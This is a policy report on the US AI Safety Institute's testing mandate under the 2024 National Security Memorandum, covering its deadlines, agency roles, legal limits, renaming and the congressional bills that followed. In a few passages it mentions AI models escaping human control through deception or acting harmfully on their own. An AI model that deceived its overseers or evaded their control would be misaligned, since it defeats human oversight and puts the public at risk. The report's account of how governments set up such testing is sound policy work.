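# The US AI Safety Institute's Mandate to Test Frontier AI Models under the 2024 National Security Memorandum

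## What the memorandum asked for, from whom and by when

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which gave federal agencies instructions about artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns how the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other departments should buy, use and protect AI. Section 3.3 is meant to let the government find out, preferably before the public gets access, whether a company's new AI model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Biden gave the main role in that work to the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, and assigned the classified parts to agencies experienced in handling classified information.

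The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives instructions to named agencies, often with deadlines. Officials call these instructions taskings.

### The institute and the order behind the memorandum

The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it in November 2023, about a year before Biden signed NSM-25, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its job was to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would also help develop testing standards and give outside researchers places to run tests. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director, as the department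 reported in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI*. The office has since changed its name twice, and its current web page is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "The institute" here means the office under any of its names.

NIST (2023) presented the institute as part of its response to Executive Order 14110, the general order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Two passages of that order (Federal Register, 2023) lead directly to NSM-25.

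In section 4.1 of Executive Order 14110, Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development. These had to include procedures for red-teaming, a structured effort to find a system's flaws by attacking it as an adversary would. The same section gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan its own tools for evaluating AI models, covering nuclear, biological and chemical threats among others. So the two agencies with the most to do under NSM-25 already had related work under way.

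In section 4.8 of his executive order, Biden gave the national security adviser and a deputy White House chief of staff 270 days to submit a draft of the memorandum. He wanted it to cover, in particular, the government's own use of AI for national security and adversaries' use of AI. Neither topic included testing commercial models before release. NSM-25 added that testing in section 3.3, which it described as consistent with the order's broader safety tasks and as clarifying which agency does what.

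The 270 days ran out on 26 July 2024, and Biden signed the memorandum 90 days later. This was not necessarily a missed deadline, because the order set a date for submitting a proposal but none for signing it. The timing still mattered because, if he had signed in July, the first testing deadlines would have come due in November 2024, while he was still in office.

### Two kinds of model and two kinds of test

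Section 3.3 contains two terms for powerful models, which overlap but differ in meaning. NSM-25 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. It contrasts these with the previous generation of AI systems, which tended to do one job each, such as recognising faces or voices. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a model that was at the frontier in October 2024 dropped out of the category as better ones appeared.

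The other term, dual-use foundation model, comes from Executive Order 14110, and its criteria are more specific:

- The developer trains the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that the model learns from raw data without people labelling it first.
- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
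- It performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model capable of such tasks still counts even if its safeguards block dangerous requests.

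The memorandum uses several terms for AI models, and the choice of term affects what an agency had to do. Biden told the institute to test *frontier* models but to write guidance about *dual-use foundation* models. He told the National Security Agency (NSA) to test "AI models". For chemical and biological threats, the memorandum refers to "advanced AI models", which it does not define.

Testing can also be either unclassified or classified. The methods used in unclassified testing are not state secrets, although a company may still want its results kept confidential. Classified testing uses secret threat information, test questions or facilities, and only people with a security clearance see the method or the results. Some testing needs to be classified because a tester checking whether a model knows something dangerous about nuclear weapons has to know the right answer, which may itself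 be secret. American law has a special category for such nuclear information, restricted data, and Biden wanted the Energy Department's testing facilities to be able to use it. Even a list of questions could show an adversary which knowledge the government considers critical.

Both kinds of testing were voluntary for the companies. Biden's orders applied to agencies, and an agency could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed to share it.

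### Who was to test what

The memorandum directed the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, to build "an enduring capability" to lead unclassified pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a developer releases a model to the public. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy (a model acting harmfully on its own) and, where appropriate, other risks, as well as risks to civil rights and privacy. Biden also directed the institute to serve as the companies' main point of contact in government for testing. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of* (2024), held the evening before the release, an official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute.

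As an exception to the institute's lead, the Energy Department would handle nuclear risk, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Energy was to run both the unclassified and the classified nuclear tests. For cyber risk, the institute would run the unclassified tests, and the NSA would run the classified ones through its AI Security Center (AISC).

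The memorandum assigned classified work on chemical and biological threats to "The United States Government," so no single agency was responsible for all of it, but it gave named agencies specific tasks. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to write a roadmap together, in consultation with the Defense Department. The Energy Department was also to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests, and Homeland Security was to provide expertise and threat information on an ongoing basis.

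Short summaries tend to blur this division. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats, in coordination with others. CSIS analysts describe the classified cyber tasking as an instruction to the institute to collaborate with the NSA, but the memorandum gave the instruction to the NSA, with the institute as its partner. Both descriptions are fair as shorthand but are a poor guide to which agency was responsible for what.

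Any agency could still test AI systems it was considering buying, but this testing fell outside the scheme. The institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited the government's own national security uses. If the NSA tried out a chatbot for its analysts, that would not count towards the testing that section 3.3 assigned to the NSA.

The memorandum also has a classified annex, which an official on the press call said "primarily addresses adversary threats". The public text describes it similarly. The annex evidently assigns tasks too, because section 6 of the memorandum requires agencies to report on their work under it. Some of those tasks could concern testing, but nobody without a clearance can check.

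### The deadlines

The memorandum sets each deadline as a number of days from 24 October 2024, so a 120-day deadline falls on 21 February 2025. The other dates below are calculated the same way.

| Task | Agency | Operative verb | Days | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for classified cyber tests | NSA, through the AISC | "shall develop" | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Capability for nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | "shall seek to develop" | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
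| Tests of at least two frontier models before release | The institute | "shall pursue", "subject to private sector cooperation" | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Guidance for developers on managing risks from dual-use foundation models | The institute | "shall issue" | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Benchmarks or other methods for assessing general capabilities | The institute | "shall develop or recommend" | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
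| First nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | Energy | "shall use" the new capability "to complete" | 180, and no more than 30 after the NNSA gets the model | 22 April 2025 |
| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | "shall coordinate to develop" | 210 | 22 May 2025 |
| Report to the President on safety assessments of frontier models | The institute | "shall submit", then at least annually | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
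| Report to the President on nuclear and radiological evaluations | Energy | "shall submit", then at least annually | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| Pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy | "shall establish" | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| Report to the President on all taskings (section 6) | Commerce, Energy, Defense, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and others | "shall each submit", then annually | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
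| Sharing of test results with the institute | Every agency that conducts or funds AI safety tests | "shall share" | 30 after each test | Continuous |

Ten of these rows are taskings from section 3.3 with a fixed date. The institute and the Energy Department each had sole responsibility for four, although officials were presenting the memorandum as the institute's charter. The NSA had one, and the roadmap was joint. Section 3.3 also contains three dated taskings on related subjects, such as standards for publishing biological models and guidance on computer-based biological research. The last was due on day 540, 17 April 2026.

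Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after the memorandum, so every deadline in section 3.3 fell to the Trump administration. Only two dated tasks in the public text came due under Biden: a working group on buying AI, on day 30, and a coordination group of the agencies' chief AI officers, on day 45. The next deadlines, at 90 days, came two days after he left office.

At the time, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out in its science policy news that most of the deadlines would fall after Biden left office, which left much of the work to the next administration's discretion. A week before the November 2024 election, in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted that a Trump administration would probably "just pull the plug". In the same article,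 Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made the more hopeful point that the tasks and dates came out of months of detailed discussion among the agencies. If so, the agencies presumably had some say in what they would do and by when.

Castro was right in the end, though it took more than sixteen months. NSM-25 stayed formally in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump rescinded it through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Every fixed date in the table had passed by then, so no agency can say that the instruction lapsed before the work was due. The annual reports are a partial exception, because the first were due in July 2025 but the memorandum was rescinded a few weeks before the second were due.

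### How to judge whether an agency did the work

The verbs in the table impose different duties. The NSA's verb, "shall develop", required the agency to have a capability for rapid classified cyber tests by 21 February 2025. The Energy Department had the same 120 days for its nuclear tests but only had to "seek to develop" the capability, so an honest attempt that fell short would have been enough. Sixty days later, however, the department had to use the capability to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, which it could hardly do if the attempt had failed.

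The institute's most prominent task had the softest wording. It had to "pursue" tests of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation", so if it had asked and every company had refused, it could have complied without testing anything. The benchmark task was also lenient, because the institute could recommend someone else's benchmarks instead of developing new ones. The guidance task was stricter because it required the institute to issue guidance.

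Read literally, section 3.3 required very little testing to be finished by a given date. The NSA had to develop a capability to test models, the three agencies working on chemical and biological threats had to produce a roadmap, and Energy had to set up a pilot project "capable of" running such tests. Only one of the ten dated taskings required a finished test. This was Energy's nuclear evaluation, due by 22 April 2025, and it depended on a developer giving the NNSA a model to evaluate. The drafters seem to have been more concerned with building the capacity to test models than with testing a particular number of them in the first nine months.

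Two general provisions weakened these requirements further. Agencies had to carry out the memorandum "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency that lacked the money could cite that as a reason for not complying. The memorandum also created no rights enforceable in court, so no outsider could sue over a missed deadline.

An auditor with access can settle questions of this kind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did so for part of Executive Order 14110. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2024, found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it examined, which had come due by the end of March 2024. GAO assessed the agencies' documentation and interviewed officials, and it had picked requirements with clear expectations about what should exist by when. An outsider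 looking at section 3.3 has no such access to the classified half, and a verb like "pursue" is much harder to audit.

This report sorts the taskings into four verdicts. A tasking counts as carried out if public evidence shows that the agency took the action the tasking required, whatever its motive. Work that predates the memorandum can therefore count. On the press call, for example, an official said that the institute had already secured voluntary agreements to test new systems before release. Late work also counts, but the report notes the delay. A tasking is partly carried out if the evidence covers only some of what Biden asked for, such as guidance on a few of the listed topics.

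The verdict "not carried out" requires either an official admission or the absence of something the public would have seen if it existed. Guidance for AI developers falls in the second group because developers have to be able to read it, so if none turns up, the institute almost certainly did not issue any. A report sent to the President through the national security adviser, or a classified cyber test, could exist without any public trace. The agency may have done the work on time and had no reason to tell anyone, or it may have done nothing and had good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so these cases get the fourth verdict, "no public evidence either way."

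## The institute as industry's main contact, and its legal authority

When Biden signed the memorandum, the institute already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made in August 2024. These led MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, to call it "ahead of the curve". The institute therefore did not need section 3.3 to talk to companies or test their models. The section made it the agency that other agencies were supposed to go through on most testing matters.

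### What the contact role covered

Subsection 3.3(c) of the memorandum made the institute the "primary" point of contact with private AI developers for one purpose, to "facilitate" voluntary testing of frontier models before and after their public release. The next sentence, on the capability to *lead* testing, covers only unclassified tests before release. Biden put no agency in charge of unclassified tests after release. This gap matters because a developer can update a model later, and users can find ways around its safeguards that testers did not anticipate.

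Although the institute was the "primary" contact, section 3.3 did not bar other agencies from talking to developers, and some of them had to. The Energy Department, for instance, was to create the "technical and legal tooling" for moving companies' proprietary models into its test facilities, which is hard to do without negotiating with the companies.

Subsection 3.3(e)(iv) gave the institute a second duty, to pass on warnings. If the institute or any other agency concluded that someone could use a dual-use foundation model to do significant harm to the public, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer and suggesting mitigations. For example, if biologists at Homeland Security were alarmed by a model, the company would normally hear about it from the institute. The provision covers dual-use foundation models, including older ones that are no longer at the frontier.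 The drafters did not define significant harm or set a deadline for passing on a warning, and developers had no duty to reply.

The memorandum limits the institute's role. The Department of Energy led the assessment of nuclear risk, but the memorandum makes this exception in the sentence about leading tests, so the institute could still have introduced a company to Energy's testers. The scheme also did not cover agencies' tests of models they might buy. A developer selling to the Pentagon could therefore have two sets of government testers examining the same unreleased model, with the institute as the contact for only one of them. Agencies did have to send the institute the results of "safety testing", but it is unclear whether that includes testing whether a product is suitable to buy.

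The memorandum excludes only the government's own national security uses, so the institute could test a model for dangers to the public even while an intelligence agency was judging the same model for its own work. The law firm Covington summarises the exclusion more broadly, as meaning that the institute's testing responsibilities do not apply to AI systems used for national security purposes. On that reading, the institute would lose responsibility for a model as soon as a security agency started using it. The difference matters because the leading developers sell to both security agencies and the public.

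### What a presidential memorandum can do

A president can tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same legal force as an executive order, so the document's title makes little difference. Power over private companies has to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. The Constitution also allows agencies to spend only what Congress has appropriated.

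Biden could use the memorandum to order the institute to ask companies for models and the NSA to coordinate with the institute, but he could not use it to make a company hand over a model, give the institute a new power to demand one, or fund the work. Section 3.3 repeatedly uses the word "voluntary", which describes the legal position as well as the policy.

When a statute gives the government power over companies, it can require them to share information, as it did under Executive Order 14110. In section 4.2 of that order, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training activities, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the weights were protected, and hand over red-team test results. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty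 applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Someone who wilfully refuses can face a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The order only compelled companies to report. They had to share the results of their own tests, but they did not have to let the government run any, and they did not need permission to release a model. Critics disputed whether a law about defence production authorised even the reporting requirement. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before a court had settled the question.

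### The statutes behind the institute

FedScoop notes that the institute still "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, so it relies on NIST's powers under title 15 of the US Code.

The oldest source of the institute's legal authority is NIST's organic act, the law that establishes the agency and sets out its functions (section 271 onwards). It authorises NIST to develop measurements and test methods, help industry with technical problems and enter into contracts, including cooperative research arrangements. Evaluating a product that a company submits is ordinary work for such an agency.

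Congress used the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to add provisions on AI to the organic act, where they now form section 22A (section 278h-1 of the Code). Section 22A directs NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also lets NIST set up testbeds, which are facilities or virtual environments for trying out AI systems, including to learn how they fail or could be attacked. This is the closest existing law comes to authorising the institute's work, but it predates ChatGPT and does not mention frontier models, testing before release or weapons.

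The third statute (section 3710a) covers cooperative research and development agreements. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a joint project with a company, but it cannot pay the company. The law also bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information that the company provides. NIST used such agreements for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that it gathered in 2024 to help with the institute's work. Covington calls the August 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, a term usually used for looser arrangements.

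Together, these laws give the institute enough authority to test a model that its developer shares willingly. They do not authorize it to demand a model, order changes to one or punish anyone. They also do not require the institute to exist, so a Commerce secretary could close it and give its work to another part of NIST.

### If a developer releases a dangerous model anyway

Suppose, while NSM-25 was in force, a company lent the institute an unreleased model and testers found that it could break into water utilities' control systems with very little human help. The institute would share its findings with the company and recommend mitigations, such as stronger safeguards or a release limited to trusted users. It would also inform the national security adviser and any other agencies that needed to know. The company might reply that the test was unrealistic and release the model the following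 week.

The institute could then only repeat its advice and offer to keep testing. It had no power to delay the release, impose a fine, recall the model or ask a court for an order. Section 3.3 does not provide for warning the public, and officials who published what the company had told them in confidence could be committing a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. The institute could avoid that problem by testing the model as an ordinary customer once it was on sale, because those results would not depend on the company's secrets.

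Other parts of the government have stronger powers than the institute, though none of those powers were designed for this situation. If the danger were nuclear, the Energy Department would be better placed to act, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts the disclosure of secret nuclear weapons information and allows the government to go to court to stop it. The department's annual report to the President was to recommend any action needed to keep a model from revealing such information. The act would not help if the danger were to a water utility.

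Export controls are another possibility. Mills (2026) writes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June 2026 requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The article appeared on a small AI news site, so it is weak evidence for such a significant step. If it is right, the department, whose testing office has no powers, used export law to restrict a developer's models. An export licence controls who abroad can obtain a model and does not forbid domestic sales, but requiring one could severely affect a company with customers around the world.

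Some members of Congress want the government to have a more direct power. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill of July 2026 that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The bill's sponsors presumably thought that existing law gave the government no clear authority to do so.

### Is a contact without powers a good idea?

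The main argument for using an office like this is that companies will be more candid with it. A company that shows an unreleased model to a regulator may be giving it evidence against itself, so its lawyers will want to limit what the regulator sees. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so they have less to fear from it. Good testing also takes more cooperation than a legal order can easily produce. Testers often need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and they need engineers who will explain why a test went wrong.

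Having a single contact also saves a developer from explaining the same model to five agencies. A civilian office can publish its methods and work with universities and foreign partners more easily than the NSA can. Covington noted in 2024 that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give developers feedback on safety improvements.

The most serious objection to a voluntary system is that it depends on the companies' consent, which is least reliable when testing matters most. A developer can volunteer when it expects good results and stay away when it fears bad ones. In the system's defense, voluntary testing was available and could begin quickly. Two leading developers had signed up before the memorandum existed, and compulsory testing would have needed a law that Congress had not passed. That still leaves open what happens when a company refuses. For a short time,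 the compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110 partly filled this gap, because a company that refused the institute's tests still had to disclose the results of its own tests.

Given NIST's existing powers, the lack of a statute matters less for testing than for whether the institute lasts. Congress has acknowledged the office by funding it, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts the appropriation for fiscal 2026 at up to $10 million. But appropriations expire, and developers have to decide whether to share their most valuable secrets with an office that may change next year. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute without needing a vote in Congress, although it remained industry's contact.

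Overlap with the security agencies is harder to judge. The memorandum divided the work by subject and level of secrecy, and had agencies share their results with the institute. That is sensible in principle, but the security agencies have advantages the institute lacks, such as secret threat information and, in the Pentagon's case, large contracts, which give suppliers a commercial reason to answer its questions promptly. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026) describes a bill that would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. If it passed, the Pentagon would have its own formal channel for compulsory reports from some of the same companies.

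### Attempts to put the institute into law

Members of both parties have been trying since 2024 to give the institute a basis in law. In April 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the AI Safety Institute. In the House, Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have created a similar centre at NIST under a different name. Committees approved both bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

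The same four senators tried again in February 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST 90 days to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation and would add a section on it to NIST's organic act. The centre would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, and would itself assess those systems using only public or volunteered information. Its seventeen listed functions include watermarking and a list of occupations that need AI training, but not testing models before release. The bill would make the office permanent but give it a much less focused job than NSM-25 did.

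Obernolte's plans in the House are closer to the memorandum. MeriTalk reported that they build on recommendations from a bipartisan AI task force he co-led in the previous Congress. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Cybersecurity Dive says would give the institute $300 million over three years. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the institute would write voluntary guidance but also have a role in a compulsory system. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their risk management plans and hire outside auditors. The institute would license these auditors and receive their findings. That would weaken the argument from candour, since companies would be showing unreleased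 models to an office that also supervised their auditors. Most criticism of the draft concerned a different provision, which would override many state AI laws.

Two weeks later Obernolte introduced a much narrower bill, H.R. 9363. It still has a heading from his 2024 bill, "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability". The U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted that June, would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation and write the voluntary model into law:

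- Companies could sign voluntary agreements for evaluations of national security risks, both classified and unclassified.
- Anything they gave the centre would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could make it public only with their consent.
- No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.
- The director would have no regulatory or enforcement powers.
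- The centre would receive an authorised $20 million a year and could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on pay and appointments.
- The law would expire after five years.

These terms would answer the complaint about legal footing but give the office no power to compel developers. A developer in the water-utility example could still go ahead with its release, and the ban on regulatory use would make it harder for other agencies to act on what the institute had learned. The bill would also change the 2024 division of labour by including nuclear and radiological threats, which Biden had assigned to the Energy Department, in its list of risks for evaluation. The director would have to consult the energy secretary, among others, but the department would not have the lead. The draft does not designate a primary point of contact, so passing it would secure the office but not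 restore its position ahead of other agencies.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June 2026. Members added work on standards for AI agents, on interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs) and on AI systems that carry out AI research themselves, but they could not agree on funding. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on technical experts. Chairman Brian Babin supported a higher budget but did not want a dispute over the figure to endanger the bill.

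In July, Obernolte moved the rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the Great American draft. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month later, one of the bill's supporters was still pressing for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

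H.R. 9363 has had no recorded action since the committee vote, according to AIP's bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The next day, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the House had gone home until after the November elections. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had hoped for floor votes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, according to Rep. Lofgren's office. Any bill that has not become law by then will have to be reintroduced.

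## How the institute and its mandate changed after January 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, he revoked the executive order behind NSM-25 that day but left the memorandum in place. The institute's mandate remained valid for the next sixteen months, even as the new administration dismantled the AI policies of the president who had issued it. During and after that period, the institute lost its founding director, changed its name twice and moved closer to the White House.

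### Was the memorandum still in force?

*Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on inauguration day, revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110 but not NSM-25. It also required two reviews that could have ended NSM-25 later. Trump's domestic and economic policy directors were to examine everything the government had done under the revoked orders. The national security adviser was to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend, by 6 March, which ones to rescind.

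Eight days after that deadline, Trump's *Executive Order 14236* (2025) revoked 18 more of Biden's actions, including two national security memoranda, one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms sales. NSM-25 was again not on the list. Trump gave no reason for leaving it out, so he may have decided to keep it or only postponed the decision.

A third review dealt with AI alone. In Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told three advisers to look for anything done under Executive Order 14110 that conflicted with his policy of "global AI dominance". Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. The order did not name NSM-25, and whether the review covered it is debatable. Biden had commissioned the memorandum in Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which makes it an action under that order in the ordinary sense.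 But he signed it as president, and an agency head cannot rescind a president's memorandum. The energy secretary, for example, could at most have suspended the department's own work under it.

Observers treated the memorandum as still in force. Before the inauguration, the legal think tank LawAI had noted that Trump could rescind it on his first day, but that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations. In April 2025 Brianna Rosen, host of the Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, described it as "still in place". Her guest Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, presumed that the review of work under the revoked order covered the memorandum, and was waiting to see the result. Fourteen months later, The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* described the memorandum as having governed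 AI in national security since 2024.

The podcast also suggests why Trump might have left NSM-25 in place. That month the White House budget office had issued new rules on how agencies use AI, but they did not cover defence and intelligence systems, which NSM-25 still governed. Rescinding it without a substitute would have left a gap in the rules for those systems. Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026 and replaced it in the same document. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the replacement blamed NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors, which are complaints about how the government buys and uses AI. If Trump kept NSM-25 to avoid that gap, section 3.3 survived because the administration wasn't ready to replace other parts of the memorandum.

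Section 3.3 therefore stayed in force, but none of Trump's three orders from early 2025 contains an instruction to stop or continue its taskings. An agency may have received one privately, especially about classified work.

Some related work continued. The NNSA applied to the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* lists the NNSA's inability to quickly evaluate models for nuclear security threats as one of the problems to solve. This is weak evidence about NSM-25, because the NNSA had its own reasons to want that capability. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the clearest public sign that part of the mandate would continue.

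### Departures and a new name

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. Later that month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Such employees are mostly recent hires and are easier to dismiss than established civil servants, so the institute, which was only a year old, was more exposed than NIST's older laboratories. But the figure covered planned dismissals across the whole agency and does not show how many people the institute lost. The headline of Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (June 2026) described US security teams as "gutted" by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, but this is a general judgement about government teams, not a count of staff lost.

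On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Anyone who stopped reading there might have expected an end to the testing. The duties Lutnick then listed were in fact close to those in NSM-25:

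| | NSM-25, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact role | Government's primary contact with AI developers | Industry's primary contact in government |
| Purpose of the contact | Voluntary testing before and after release, for safety, security and trustworthiness | Testing and joint research on using and securing AI |
| Systems covered | Frontier models | Commercial AI systems |
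| Tests to lead | Unclassified tests before release | Unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Risks named | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy and others | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as examples |
| Adversaries' models | No separate task in section 3.3 | Assess their capabilities and look for back doors and foreign influence |

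The memorandum and Lutnick's 2025 statement both use the phrase "primary point of contact". They also list the same first three risks in the same order, but the statement leaves out system autonomy. Whoever wrote the statement had probably seen the memorandum's wording. Lutnick gave his three risks as examples, so the institute could still test for autonomy, but its department no longer told it to.

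The timing also changed, because Lutnick put the institute in charge of unclassified evaluations without specifying when they should happen. On paper, that covered tests after release, which section 3.3 had left out. It also meant the institute could do what Lutnick asked by testing a model the public was already using, which is less useful for catching dangers before release.

A commerce secretary cannot override a president's memorandum, so NSM-25 took precedence wherever it conflicted with Lutnick's statement. In June 2026, the White House replaced NSM-25 with a document that is not addressed to the Commerce Department. The contact role has since depended mainly on Lutnick's statement, which he or a successor could withdraw at any time.

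Dropping "safety" from the name matched a wider change of emphasis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The distinction fits the American office's duties only loosely, because Lutnick's list still included testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, which has little to do with protecting the model from attack. Much of what Biden's officials had called safety testing continued under the name of security.

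In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave the institute a larger role. The institute was to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies expert in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. It was also to examine Chinese models for censorship and security weaknesses, and to host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare evaluation methods. The plan also recommended recruiting leading AI researchers to the institute.

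The plan only recommended these actions, and it set no date or minimum number of tests. It was good evidence that the administration wanted the institute to keep testing, but it gave no way to judge whether the institute had done enough. NSM-25's target of two models was modest, but an outsider could check whether the institute had met it.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, an AI researcher, became director in April 2026 and lasted four days. The White House pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, according to a report in The Hill cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). A director with ties to one developer has a potential conflict of interest when the institute tests that company's models and its rivals'. But many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that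 build them. Other qualified candidates may not apply if ties to a company that is out of favour can end an appointment within a week.

Chris Fall took over the same month. He had been director of the Energy Department's Office of Science and a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Fall resigned on 20 July, twelve days before agencies were due to finish designing a new voluntary framework for testing models. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official's explanation that the appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman became acting head while continuing to run NIST, the parent agency. He had already spent weeks assessing candidates, and officials expected to name a permanent director within a few more, but the post was still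 empty in November.

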